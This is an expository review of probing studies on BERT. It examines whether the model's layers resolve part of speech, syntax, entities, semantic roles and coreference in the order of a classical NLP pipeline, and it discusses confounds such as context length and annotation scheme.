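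The projection method is also crude. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports a rerun on masked words, which BERT normally predicts with 57.0% accuracy. Removing dependency labels with the original method lowered accuracy to 17.0%, but removing random directions lowered it further, to 9.2%. When LEACE, a newer method that removed at most 45 directions, was used to remove the labels, accuracy fell only to 48.2%, and its random control did almost no damage. BERT does seem to use dependency labels, but much less than the original figures suggest.

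### Removal at different layers

To test the order, Elazar and colleagues removed a property from one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run as usual. They did this for coarse parts of speech, entities, and the starts and ends of phrases.

With masked words, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. The damage peaked at layer 4 for entities, layers 5 and 7 for the starts of phrases, and layer 6 for the ends. The pipeline account predicts the early peak for parts of speech. But entities came before phrases here, whereas both 2019 scores put constituents slightly before entities. The phrase task here is not quite the same as the 2019 constituent task, since finding where a phrase begins is easier than saying what kind of phrase it is. Removing information about the starts of phrases also did little damage, so its peaks may not mean much.

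A probe can identify a masked word's part of speech accurately only towards the top of BERT. Yet when Elazar and colleagues removed this information at layer 2, later layers never properly recovered it, and probes on those layers scored only 33% to 42%, compared with 32% for guessing. BERT apparently needs partial part-of-speech information early on to compute the rest. This is the best evidence from the removal experiments for an early first step, and comparing probe accuracies would not have revealed it.

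The results differ when the words are visible, as they were in the 2019 study. Removing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11 (41 points more than the control), as did removing entity information (31 points more). Elazar and colleagues see this as partly conflicting with the 2019 order, in which parts of speech should matter early.

However, a late peak need not mean that BERT works out the property late. When part-of-speech information was removed from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points, because those layers could largely restore it. After removal from a higher layer, the loss was 17 to 46 points. BERT could therefore identify parts of speech early and keep them to the top, and removing them could still do the most damage at layer 11. Having few layers left to restore the information cannot fully explain the peak, though, because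 removal at layer 12 caused a smaller loss, about 28 points.

Removing a property shows where BERT's later steps depend on it, which may be well above the layer where it first becomes available. Later components of a classical pipeline depend on earlier results in the same way. The experiment also covers only three of the pipeline's steps, and it tests parsing only through phrase boundaries. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) used a related method in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* to show that BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses when predicting words. This is good evidence of use, but it can't establish an order because it concerns only one property.

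### Tokens that behave like magnets

Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, claim new support for the pipeline, although Penn was one of the 2022 critics. For a given token, they measured the cosine similarity between its vector and every other vector in the text, then used linear regression to test how well these similarities predict the other vectors' lengths. If the prediction is good, they call the token a "magnet". The magnet is attracting if vectors that point in its direction are longer, and repelling if they are shorter.

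In 100 paragraphs of English, function words such as "the" and "of" tended to be repelling magnets in the early layers of BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5, Gemma3 and Llama3.2, and the pattern weakened in later layers. This is weak evidence that BERT processes syntax early. A word like "the" is a function word in almost any sentence, so the stored embeddings can already supply most of the distinction between function words and content words.

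The more relevant experiment is on BERT alone. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it separately for part-of-speech tagging and for sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative). They then removed strong magnets by replacing their vectors with zeros, targeting repelling magnets in the early layers and attracting ones in the late layers. As a control, they removed an equal number of random tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

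| Layer | Tagging, magnets removed | Tagging, random tokens removed | Sentiment, magnets removed | Sentiment, random tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 77.9 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 78.5 | 80.8 | 83.8 |
| 3 | 42.7 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| 10 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 85.1 | 91.7 |
| 11 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 76.3 | 91.0 |
| 12 | 90.2 | 92.9 | 69.6 | 90.4 |

The paper gives the accuracies without removal as 91.5% for tagging and 94.9% for sentiment, but the two figures are probably swapped, since tagging accuracy stays at 94.9% after removal in two of the late layers.

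Removing magnets at layers 2 and 3 clearly hurts tagging far more than sentiment classification. The contrast at layer 1 is weaker than it looks. Sentiment accuracy falls to 61.1% there, and because guessing would get about half of the labels right, that fall removes nearly three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing.

Tagging accuracy at the late layers 10 and 11 is identical to four decimal places whether magnets or random tokens are removed. Zeroing many tokens should affect their tags, so the tagging model probably had few or no strong attracting magnets in these layers, which left almost nothing to remove. If so, the result cannot show that tagging is independent of late magnets.

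Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT for question answering and found that answer tokens were more repelling than other tokens in layers 9 to 12. Neither this task nor sentiment analysis is a step in the classical pipeline, and fine-tuning may have created the patterns in the later layers. The study is therefore a coarse comparison of tagging with two tasks about meaning, in models that differ from the frozen BERT used in 2019.

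### Predicting the vectors from the labels

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) use an encoding probe, which reverses the usual direction by predicting a model's vectors from linguistic features with linear regression. They then leave out a group of features and measure the increase in unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the vectors that the regression fails to predict. This increase shows what the group contributes beyond the other features. As in conditional probing, word identity is already included, so syntax is credited only with what it adds beyond that.

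They tested BERT-base, RoBERTa, ModernBERT and several speech models. For the text models, one group of features contained fastText's context-free word vectors, and the other contained parts of speech, dependency labels, depth in the syntax tree, word position and sentence length. Each group contributed something the other didn't at every layer of BERT, and the word vectors always contributed more. Part of that lead may come from how many numbers the vectors contain. In one of the speech models, cutting them from 100 numbers to 25 reduced their contribution to about 57% of what it had been.

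The results support the view that BERT's vectors contain syntax as well as word identity, but they give no evidence about the order of tasks. Shen and colleagues removed parts of speech and dependency labels together, so the results cannot separate even the first two steps of the pipeline. Removing each one separately, and doing the same for entities, semantic roles and coreference, would show how the contribution of each changes from layer to layer.

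## Are all examples of one task resolved at the same depth?

Tenney and colleagues claimed only that the order holds on average, and random variation between sentences would barely change an average over thousands of them. Systematic variation is a bigger problem. If long examples need more layers than short ones, and one task's test set has more long examples than another's, the gap between the tasks' expected layers may mostly reflect example length rather than the kind of linguistic information involved.

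In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021), Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend tested whether examples of the same task with different context lengths are resolved at the same depth. They repeated the 2019 measurement on BERT-base for every task except parts of speech, where examples hardly vary in length because each is a single word. They confirmed the 2019 findings but disputed the interpretation, which assumes that a task's type (lexical, syntactic or semantic) determines its layer.

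### Longer examples have higher expected layers

The context length of an example is the number of tokens from the first to the last token of its target span or spans. It is 1 for the entity "Disney" and 2 for the semantic role that links "Mary" to "pushed" in "Mary pushed John". For two phrases that refer to the same person, it also counts every token between them.

Slobodkin and colleagues meant context length as the minimum amount of text that BERT has to process to get an example right. It can be too low for single spans. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", "toronto" has a context length of 1, but only the other words show that it is a team. The measure makes more sense for examples that link two spans, because the distance between them is then part of the problem.

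They first calculated each task's expected layer from the shortest test examples alone, then raised the length limit one token at a time. Adding longer examples raised the expected layer for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations. Next, they sorted the examples into separate ranges, such as 0–2 and 3–5 tokens, and grouped the longest examples in a final range. Three tokens was the narrowest width that left at least 1% of a task's examples in every range.

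Long examples probably need more layers because they contain more words that could mislead the model. This fits the agreement experiment by Jawahar and colleagues, in which nouns of the opposite number between a hidden verb and its subject made the verb's number hard to predict. Distance alone doesn't explain the need for more layers, since a token in BERT can draw on every other token within a single layer. Context length may therefore be partly a rough proxy for difficulty.

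### How a task can be both earlier and later than another

In every length range, dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities. But when Slobodkin and colleagues compared dependencies of nine or more tokens with entities of three to five, the dependencies had the higher expected layer. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

It can happen because a task's overall expected layer is a weighted average of the expected layers of its length ranges:

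overall expected layer = (n₁G₁E₁ + n₂G₂E₂ + …) / (n₁G₁ + n₂G₂ + …)

For each range, n is its share of the task's examples, G is the total gain in score over layer 0, and E is the range's own expected layer. The formula follows from the definition of the expected layer and is exact for accuracy but approximate for F1. A range counts for more if it has many examples or if BERT's layers improve its score a lot.

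Here is an invented case with two length ranges:

| | Dependencies, short | Dependencies, long | Entities, short | Entities, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the task's examples | 40% | 60% | 90% | 10% |
| Total gain, in points | 10 | 30 | 5 | 10 |
| Expected layer | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 |

Dependencies are one layer below entities in both ranges. The overall figures are

dependencies: (0.4·10·2 + 0.6·30·6) / (0.4·10 + 0.6·30) = 116/22 = 5.27

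entities: (0.9·5·3 + 0.1·10·7) / (0.9·5 + 0.1·10) = 20.5/5.5 = 3.73

So dependencies now seem to be resolved about 1.5 layers later. Long examples make up 60% of the dependency data but have 82% of the weight, because the embeddings solve fewer of them and the layers therefore add more.

Slobodkin and colleagues present their reversal as a reason to doubt that BERT runs a pipeline. It does show that a raw expected layer is weak evidence for one. But when length is held constant, dependencies come first, which is the order expected of a pipeline and the order Cao and colleagues found in their pruning experiment. Both of the 2019 scores had these two tasks in the opposite order.

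The classical order also holds in their other example when length is controlled for. Constituents had a lower expected layer than semantic roles in every length range, and the order changed only when they compared constituents of nine or more tokens with roles of two or fewer.

Comparing examples of equal length does not make the tasks equally hard, though, because length is only one of several differences between them. A dependency with a context length of six links two words with four others between them, and the probe receives only the vectors of the two linked words. An entity of the same length is a six-token name, and the probe receives the vectors of all six tokens.

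### Giving two tasks the same lengths

To compare tasks without choosing such extreme cases, Slobodkin and colleagues used mediation analysis. This method separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that does not. Here the task is the cause, the expected layer is the outcome, and context length is the intermediate variable, or mediator. The natural direct effect is the difference between two tasks when both have the length distribution of one of them:

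NDE(t₁→t₂) = sum over all length ranges c of [E(c, t₂) − E(c, t₁)] · P(c | t₁)

E(c, t) is the expected layer of task t in range c, and P(c | t₁) is the share of task t₁'s examples in that range. In the invented case, the difference between dependencies and entities is −1 in both ranges, so the natural direct effect is also −1, whichever task's length distribution is used, compared with a raw difference of about +1.5.

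In the real data, imposing the same lengths changed the gap between one pair of tasks by 1.24 layers and made it more than 50 times as large, which implies that the original gap was at most about 0.025 of a layer. The ratio is high because the original gap was so small, but a change of 1.24 layers is still large in a 12-layer model. For another pair, the gap shrank by 0.73 of a layer, or 86%, which implies a fall from about 0.85 to 0.12. In some pairs, the two tasks switched order.

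The overall expected layer weights each range by its number of examples and its gain, but the natural direct effect, as written, weights it only by the number of examples. Slobodkin and colleagues don't discuss this difference. In the invented case, dropping the gains from the weights changes the overall figures to 4.4 for dependencies and 3.4 for entities, so the gap shrinks from 1.5 layers to 1.0 even though the lengths stay the same. Some of the reported changes could therefore come from the different weighting rather than from context length.

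Whether to remove the effect of length depends on the claim being tested. Coreference often links phrases that are far apart, so limiting the task to neighbouring words would leave out much of what defines it. The raw average, which includes long examples, measures how many layers BERT typically needs to resolve pronouns in real text. The direct effect is the right figure for testing the stronger claim that BERT handles coreference late because coreference is semantic. This test is fair because the pipeline interpretation usually implies that stronger claim.

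### 196 rankings out of 5,040

If every range has a positive gain, a task's overall expected layer lies between the lowest and highest expected layers of its ranges. Each task therefore has an interval of possible values, and two tasks whose intervals overlap can rank in either order. Slobodkin and colleagues found 196 possible rankings by combining all possible length distributions for the seven tasks.

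Seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and the measurements rule out about 96% of them. If three of the tasks always came before the other four, and the order within each group were free, 6 × 24 = 144 rankings would be possible. The measurements allow only slightly more than that, which suggests a coarse order with much freedom inside it.

One of the 196 orders is constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, relations, entities, coreference and proto-roles. Among the five tasks in the classical pipeline, this order differs from the textbook one only in putting semantic roles before entities. Semantic roles and coreference seem to keep their order whatever the lengths. Slobodkin and colleagues describe the gap between them as ranging from notable to negligible, and contrast it with pairs that can reverse, such as proto-roles and relations. Semantic roles also came before coreference on all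 four scores that studies have reported for both tasks.

The count of 196 probably overstates how many rankings a fair comparison could produce. Some of these rankings require one task to have only short examples while another has only long ones. If all seven tasks had to share one length distribution, the count could not be higher and would probably be much lower. On the other hand, the count treats each range's expected layer as exact. A range may contain as little as 1% of a task's examples, and errors in its scores could make more intervals overlap, which would allow more rankings. The count also leaves out the first step of the pipeline, because parts of speech were not among the tasks.

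Another weakness is that Slobodkin and colleagues trained each probe on examples of all lengths and split only the test data by length, which took less computation than training a separate probe for each range. A probe trained mostly on short examples may learn patterns that work only for those. If it then needs higher layers for long examples, the cause could be the shortage of long examples in its training data rather than the depth at which BERT makes the information available.

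Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, deliberately created this kind of mismatch by testing probes on harder examples than they were trained on. They argue that such tests can help show whether probes really decode linguistic information. But the mismatch makes depths harder to compare. Training a separate probe for each length range would avoid it, but the probes would need equal amounts of training data, or the ranges with few examples would again be at a disadvantage.

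### Words with different tags

Part-of-speech tagging also varies from example to example, so length can't be the only source of variation within a task. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020), de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim studied Dutch text with two 12-layer models: BERTje, a BERT model for Dutch, and multilingual BERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Neither is the English BERT of the 2019 study, so the exact layers may not carry over, but the results show that an overall tagging score can hide variation within the task.

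De Vries and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer of both models, including layer 0, for a total of 26. They then analysed the 1,720 test words that at least one probe had tagged wrongly, which made up 15% of the test words.

Closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, have a small and stable set of members. On average, their scores rose over the first six layers and then levelled off, with a slight decline only for subordinating conjunctions. The open classes, which readily gain new members, were less uniform:

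- Nouns and proper nouns reached a high score quickly and then stayed fairly stable in multilingual BERT, with some decline in BERTje.
- Verbs went on improving for more layers than nouns.
- Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers.

The kinds of mistakes also changed: below layer 6, the probes more often mislabelled proper nouns as pronouns or auxiliary verbs, while above it they more often confused nouns with adjectives. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the later layers give more weight to a word's meaning than to the features that distinguish its part of speech, because BERT ultimately has to predict words rather than tags.

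Some words were not resolved at a single depth. BERTje's probes correctly tagged "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") as an adjective at the lowest layers, mistook it for a proper noun at layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and tagged it correctly again at the top. Multilingual BERT's probes similarly mistook "maar" ("but") for an adverb at layers 3 to 7.

Individual cases like these are difficult to interpret because of how the hard words were selected. If 26 probes each made independent random errors on only 0.5% of words, about 12% of all words would have at least one error. Many of the 1,720 words could therefore have been selected by chance. Runs of errors over neighbouring layers look less like chance, and averages for whole classes are more reliable than single words.

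The averages show that the layer at which a probe can tag a word depends on the word's class, even though every example is one word long. But they don't support one fixed order of classes, because nouns come before verbs here, while GridLoc's attention for tree depth fell on verbs at lower layers than on nouns. The declines in the upper layers concern only how far up the layers the information lasts.

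De Vries and colleagues also tested whether the choice of text matters. They trained probes for parts of speech and dependencies separately on Wikipedia articles and news articles, using the same annotation scheme. The mixing weights formed nearly the same curves across the layers for both. They concluded that the probes are sensitive to the task but not overly sensitive to the particular data.

This result is compatible with the warning about context length. The training sentences average about 13 tokens in the Wikipedia collection and 15 in the news collection, so their dependencies probably have similar lengths, and such a small difference is unlikely to move the weights much. The experiment also concerns mixing weights, while the warning concerns expected layers. Still, the experiment suggests that replacing one collection of ordinary edited prose with another won't change the results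 for a task much. Comparisons between tasks are more vulnerable to differences in context length, because entities and coreference links have very different typical lengths in almost any text.

### Small structures before large ones

The best test of size keeps the task the same and varies only the part of the sentence that the probe has to analyse. *Derivational Probing* (2025) does this for dependency structure in English BERT-base and BERT-large. It uses a structural probe, which learns to arrange the words of a sentence so that the distance between two words matches the number of steps between them in the dependency tree:

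distance(i, j) = ‖B·mᵢ − B·mⱼ‖

Here mᵢ and mⱼ are the vectors of two words, and B is a matrix the probe learns. As in the 2019 study, the vectors are weighted mixtures of all layers up to a given depth. An algorithm then links the words into the tree with the smallest total distance. The score is the share of correct links, ignoring direction and labels.

The researchers applied the expected-layer formula separately to the links within small structures and the links that make up the large structure. In "The film received positive reviews from critics", the small structures are phrases such as "The film" and "positive reviews". The large structure consists of the links from the main verb, "received", to "film", "reviews" and "from". The researchers used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia and trained the probes with five random seeds.

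The large structure had the highest expected layer in all four sentence types tested, in both sizes of BERT. This is good evidence that BERT makes the links within short phrases available before the links that connect the whole sentence. The probe and the type of label are the same for both kinds of link, so a difference between syntax and semantics can't explain the order.

The result doesn't seem to be an artifact of the method either. In GPT-2, which reads text from left to right, small and large structures had similar expected layers. If the metric always made large structures look late, it should have done so in GPT-2 too, although GPT-2 differs from BERT in too many ways for this to be a strict control.

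It is less clear whether "size" means height in the tree or length of links. In the sentence about the film, all the links inside the phrases join neighbouring words, while the verb's links join words up to three positions apart. The large structure is therefore higher in the tree, but its links are also longer on average. Separating the two would require comparing links of equal length at different heights. The labels also came from an automatic parser, which may make more mistakes on long links.

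The researchers also looked for a connection between depth and grammatical errors. They gave BERT 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". BERT-base gave the grammatical version a higher probability in 984 pairs and BERT-large in 983. Compared with each model's successes, the large structure tended to appear earlier when BERT-base failed and later when BERT-large failed.

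They infer that there is an optimal range of layers for putting the whole sentence together. The evidence for this is thin, because it depends on 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the two sets give opposite results. Their error bars measure variation between the five probe seeds, so they give little indication of how much the results would vary with a different set of failed sentences.

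### A word and its inflection

Two properties of a single word can also behave differently across the layers. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models for a word's lexeme and its inflection. A lexeme is the word without its grammatical endings, so "walk" and "walked" share a lexeme, while "walked" and "jumped" share an inflection. Li and Subramani also ran a control task that gave each word form a random label.

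The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on BERT-base in per cent. The control figures are the published accuracy minus the published selectivity, which is the difference in accuracy between the real task and the control.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| Control for inflection | 58.6 | 48.5 | 42.1 | 37.0 | 34.2 |
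| Lexeme | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| Control for lexeme | 76.4 | 64.1 | 53.1 | 45.0 | 40.6 |

Accuracy in identifying inflection improves by 4.3 points over layer 0, with 3.7 of those points gained within the first three layers. It then stays above 95% through the top layer. Accuracy in identifying the lexeme is highest at layer 0 and falls by 35 points by layer 12. BERT-large shows the same pattern.

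The early gain for inflection fits the idea that BERT determines the grammatical form of words in its lower layers. The gain is small, however, because most inflections can already be extracted from the stored embeddings. Accuracy on inflection falls after layer 6, although selectivity, which rises from 34.8 at layer 0 to 60.9 at layer 12, might suggest a different conclusion. Selectivity keeps rising after layer 6 only because accuracy on the control falls faster, as the identity of the word becomes harder to extract.

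The decline for lexemes is harder to interpret. There are far more lexemes than inflections to choose from, and Li and Subramani note that this difference in difficulty could explain part of the gap. They also found that the lexeme probes were barely more accurate than their controls, which they take as a sign that the probes rely mostly on surface patterns. The small margin is partly due to the task itself, because learning the lexeme of a word that appears in only one form is much like memorising a random label. Non-linear probes still identified 62.9% of lexemes at layer 12, so some of the information remains in a form that a linear probe cannot use.

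Li and Subramani also found that most errors came from rare words and rare inflections, such as superlatives, so frequency may be another mediator. If one task's test set contains more rare words than another's, the two tasks could differ in depth for that reason alone, even when the context lengths match. Nobody has recalculated the 2019 expected layers with frequency held constant.

### Span size or type of task?

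Both the type of task and the size of the example affect the expected layer. Slobodkin and colleagues found that tasks differ even at the same context length, with dependencies at a lower expected layer than entities, and constituents lower than semantic roles, in every range they compared. Within a task, the expected layer rises with context length in at least four tasks, and *Derivational Probing* reports a clear effect of size within syntax alone. No published analysis of BERT measures how much of the difference between tasks is due to each factor.

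Length probably explains more of the gap between the first and last tasks in the pipeline than of the differences between the middle ones. A part-of-speech tag concerns one word, whereas a coreference link can span several clauses, so the best-supported contrast in the 2019 order is also the one where the lengths differ most. But short spans don't always come early. Entities are usually only a few words long, yet they had a higher expected layer than dependencies of the same length.

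A stricter test would compare different tasks on the same words. The OntoNotes collection has labels for constituents, entities, semantic roles and coreference, so "Disney" can be labelled as both a noun phrase and an organisation. Because the spans and BERT vectors would be identical, neither context length nor word frequency could explain a difference in depth between the two labels. The choice of labels could still explain it, because telling a noun phrase from a verb phrase may be easier than telling an organisation from a place.

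## Does the place of semantic roles depend on the annotation scheme?

In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) took text in which the same words had semantic role labels from three annotation schemes, also called formalisms, and trained a probe on each set of labels. The 2019 study used only one of these schemes, PropBank, and its centre of gravity for semantic roles was almost the same as for dependencies.

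### Four ways to describe a purchase

All role schemes treat "bought" in "Mary bought a car" as a predicate with two arguments, "Mary" and "a car". They differ in how general the roles are. Kuznetsov (2021), in *The Role of Linguistics in Probing Task Design*, labels the sentence in three of them:

| Scheme | Entry for "bought" | "Mary" | "a car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | The verb sense buy.01 | Arg0 | Arg1 |
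| VerbNet | The verb class get-13.5.1, which also includes "order" and "hire" | Agent | Theme |
| FrameNet | The frame Commerce_buy, which also includes "purchase" and "client" | Buyer | Goods |

PropBank numbers its main roles. Arg0 is usually the participant that acts and Arg1 the one the action affects, but the exact meaning depends on the verb. In an example from *Graph Convolutions over Constituent Trees for Syntax-Aware Semantic Role Labeling* (2019), Arg0 is the creator for one sense of "make" and the writer for "write". Grammar is often enough to find the label, because the subject of an active verb is usually Arg0.

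VerbNet has about 30 roles with definitions that hold for all verbs, and it groups verbs by their grammatical behaviour. The subject of "buy" is an Agent, but the subject of "see" is an Experiencer, so the choice of role depends more on the verb than it does in PropBank. FrameNet groups words by the situation they describe, and every frame has its own roles, so a system can't choose the label Buyer unless it has recognised a purchase.

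In the semantic proto-role data that Kuznetsov and Gurevych used, annotators rated each argument from 1 to 5 on eleven properties. For "she" in "She saw a cat", the ratings include 5 for awareness, 2 for volition and 1 for being destroyed. In the sentence about the car, Mary would presumably score high on volition, and the car high on changing possession.

### The same text with three sets of labels

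Kuznetsov and Gurevych used multilingual BERT. Their English text came from a collection with PropBank labels, and the SemLink project supplied the matching VerbNet and FrameNet labels. They kept only verbs and their main roles. According to Kuznetsov, they also dropped every verb whose roles had no unambiguous match in all three schemes. This left 23,900 arguments in 11,300 sentences. A smaller German collection, also labeled in all three schemes, had 5,500 arguments in 2,800 sentences.

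Their probe was simpler than the one from 2019. It received the vector of the first word piece of the predicate and of the argument, and it had no hidden layer. It also learned separate mixing weights for the two words, whereas the 2019 study reported one set for each task. If p and a are the resulting mixtures for the predicate and the argument, the probe computes

score of role r = wᵣ·p + vᵣ·a + constant

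Here wᵣ and vᵣ are learned weights for role r, and the probe picks the role with the highest score. Its only information about the verb's sense, class or frame comes from the vectors.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the accuracy on a copy of the model with random weights in brackets.

| Scheme | English labels | English accuracy | German labels | German accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
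| PropBank | 5 | 96 (67) | 10 | 71 (49) |
| VerbNet | 23 | 94 (47) | 29 | 73 (30) |
| FrameNet | 189 | 92 (18) | 300 | 59 (10) |

Labeling the same text is a very different task under each of the three schemes. A PropBank probe gets two thirds of the English labels right without any help from BERT's training. English FrameNet labels average only about 126 examples each, compared with almost 4,800 for PropBank labels.

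### Comparing layers with anchor tasks

Very different sets of weights can have the same centre of gravity, so Kuznetsov and Gurevych also compared each role probe's full set of weights with those for simpler tasks, which they call anchor tasks. These tasks covered a word's position in the sentence, its form, its lexical unit (dictionary form and part of speech), its part of speech alone, and its dependency relation.

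They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the 2019 study had used to compare a task's weights with equal weights. For weights s from a role probe and q from an anchor task, it is

D = s₀·log(s₀/q₀) + s₁·log(s₁/q₁) + … + s₁₁·log(s₁₁/q₁₁)

Here is an invented example with three layers, where a lower divergence means more similar weights:

| Probe | Lower layer | Middle layer | Upper layer | Divergence of the role weights from this anchor |
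|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role, predicate | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – |
| Word form | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Dependencies | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The role probe uses the predicate's layers much as the word-form probe does. An older role-labelling program might also have taken the word form as an input, and Kuznetsov and Gurevych got the idea of anchors from this practice.

### Predicates shift and arguments stay

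The argument's weights resembled those for dependencies and parts of speech under all three schemes. The predicate's weights depended on the scheme. For English PropBank, they also resembled those for dependencies and parts of speech, but for VerbNet and FrameNet, they resembled those for word forms and lexical units, which are concentrated in lower layers.

The centres of gravity show the same split:

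| Probe | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Word position | 3.13 | 4.61 |
| Word form | 4.80 | 5.20 |
| Lexical unit | 4.99 | 5.09 |
| Part of speech | 5.29 | 5.75 |
| Dependency relation, head word | 5.36 | 6.01 |
| Dependency relation, dependent word | 5.57 | 5.99 |
| PropBank, predicate | 5.47 | 5.18 |
| VerbNet, predicate | 4.28 | 5.24 |
| FrameNet, predicate | 4.36 | 5.13 |
| PropBank, argument | 6.11 | 6.12 |
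| VerbNet, argument | 6.05 | 6.06 |
| FrameNet, argument | 6.16 | 5.75 |
| Inference between two sentences | 6.28 | 6.15 |

In English, changing the annotation scheme moves the predicate's centre by more than a layer, but the argument's by only 0.11 of a layer. Kuznetsov and Gurevych say their main results match the sequential order found in the 2019 study. They also see a smaller pipeline within semantic role labelling, because traditional programs worked out the predicate's sense before labelling its arguments.

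The broad order holds for the English arguments, which come after parts of speech and dependencies, but less well for semantic roles as a whole. A probe with one set of weights for both the predicate and the argument would have to compromise between them. As a rough guide, the average of their centres in English is 5.8 for PropBank, 5.3 for FrameNet and 5.2 for VerbNet, compared with 5.5 for dependencies. By this measure, PropBank roles come after dependencies, while VerbNet and FrameNet roles come before them and about level with parts of speech. In German, the averages for all three schemes are between 5.4 and 5.7, which puts them before dependencies at 6.0.

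These differences are small. Kuznetsov describes 12 vectors per token. If they are numbered 0 to 11, equal weights would give a centre of 5.5, and many of the centres are close to that. The paper gives one value per probe, with no spread over repeated runs, and shows the weights and divergences only as shades of colour. The largest effect of the scheme, and the one that most needs explaining, is the shift of more than a layer for English predicates.

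### Why German PropBank resembles FrameNet

For the German PropBank labels, unlike the English ones, the predicate's weights resemble those for word forms and lexical units, as they do for VerbNet and FrameNet. Kuznetsov and Gurevych think the history of the German labels explains this. Linguists first annotated the German text with frames, and the organisers of a 2009 competition then converted the frame roles semi-automatically into numbered PropBank labels.

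In Kuznetsov's example from the converted data, the German verbs for "welcomed", "criticised" and "regretted" belonged to the same frame, and the conversion labelled the thing being judged Arg3. It labelled the thing being "defended" Arg1, because that verb belonged to a different frame. Both are direct objects, so a probe can't use the grammar to choose between Arg3 and Arg1. It needs information about which verbs share a frame, although the labels look like ordinary PropBank numbers.

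The accuracies are consistent with this explanation. The German scores are low, probably because the converted labels depend more on the verb and are therefore harder to predict. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute the low scores to a lack of training data, but when Kuznetsov trained the English PropBank probe on smaller samples, its accuracy levelled off after 1,000 to 2,000 sentences, and the German collection has 2,800. The model also doesn't seem to be generally worse at German, since the probes for parts of speech and dependencies score as well in German as in English.

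The German schemes may also look alike because their weights are all rather flat. Kuznetsov found that smaller training sets led to more even weights, and the values for the three German predicates are close to the neutral 5.5. But in the reduced English data, the rough pattern for each task was visible with 500 to 1,000 sentences, so the German collection should be large enough to show a shift like the English one. New PropBank labels for the same German text, made without using frames, would settle the question.

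### Does the shift describe BERT or the labels?

BERT's vectors for "bought" are the same in all three probes, so the model doesn't change when the labels do. Unequal vector lengths can distort mixing weights, but they are also the same for each scheme, so they can't explain the shift either. The shift must come from the information that helps to predict the labels.

The probe scores each role by adding one part from the predicate and one part from the argument. Suppose "bought" adds 3 points to Buyer, Seller, Goods and Money, the roles of the purchase frame. "Mary", as a subject, adds 2 points to Buyer and to Communicator, a role from another frame. Buyer then scores highest with 5 points, compared with 3 for Goods and 2 for Communicator. The predicate only has to identify the frame, and for many verbs the word alone is almost enough to do this.

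The five PropBank labels apply to every verb, so knowing the verb is less useful. The predicate can still help, for instance by showing whether the verb is passive, which changes the subject's role. A FrameNet probe therefore unsurprisingly draws on layers with information about words, and a PropBank probe on layers with information about grammar. Both results could occur even if BERT had no internal step for semantic roles.

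Kuznetsov and Gurevych suggest that the lower layers implicitly encode the sense of the predicate. Their evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that these layers make the predicate word easy to identify. When they probed a copy of the model with random weights, the probes relied almost entirely on the first few layers for every task, because they could do little more than memorise words and positions. Similar memorisation may account for some of the weight on the lower layers in the trained model.

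The number of labels doesn't explain the shift on its own. VerbNet has far fewer English labels than FrameNet, yet its predicate has a slightly lower centre of gravity. German PropBank has only ten labels and still behaves like FrameNet. How strongly the role depends on the verb seems to matter more, but Kuznetsov and Gurevych didn't measure this. Conditional probing could test it by also giving the probe the verb's stored embedding. The probe would then no longer need the lower layers to identify the verb, and much of the difference between the schemes should disappear.

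FrameNet roles could have mixing weights with a lower centre of gravity than those for PropBank roles, but a higher expected layer. The expected layer leaves out the cases that the embeddings already solve, which would include many where the verb's identity is enough to determine the role. The remaining FrameNet cases might need more context than the remaining PropBank cases.

### Verb senses and sets of roles

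Conia and Navigli (2022), in *Probing for Predicate Argument Structures in Pretrained Language Models*, tested verb senses directly in several models, including English BERT-base. One probe predicted the verb's sense, and another predicted its roleset, which here means the set of roles that appear with the verb in the sentence. Each probe received only the predicate's vector, a weighted mixture of the layers, and the labels came from PropBank.

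The table gives linear-probe results for English verbs, with accuracy for senses and F1 for rolesets, both in per cent.

| Vector of the predicate | Sense | Roleset |
|---|---|---|
| From a model with random weights | 84.8 | 72.8 |
| Input embedding only | 84.7 | 75.1 |
| Top four layers, joined together | 92.8 | 85.3 |
| Weighted mixture of the layers | 94.4 | 85.7 |

The embedding is no better than random vectors at identifying the sense. Most verbs in the data have their first listed sense, so a probe can usually get the sense right from the word alone. The other ten points or so require context. This weakens the idea that the low-layer weights for FrameNet and VerbNet predicates reflect verb senses, especially since Conia and Navigli's sense probe spread its weights rather evenly across the layers, with slightly more towards the top.

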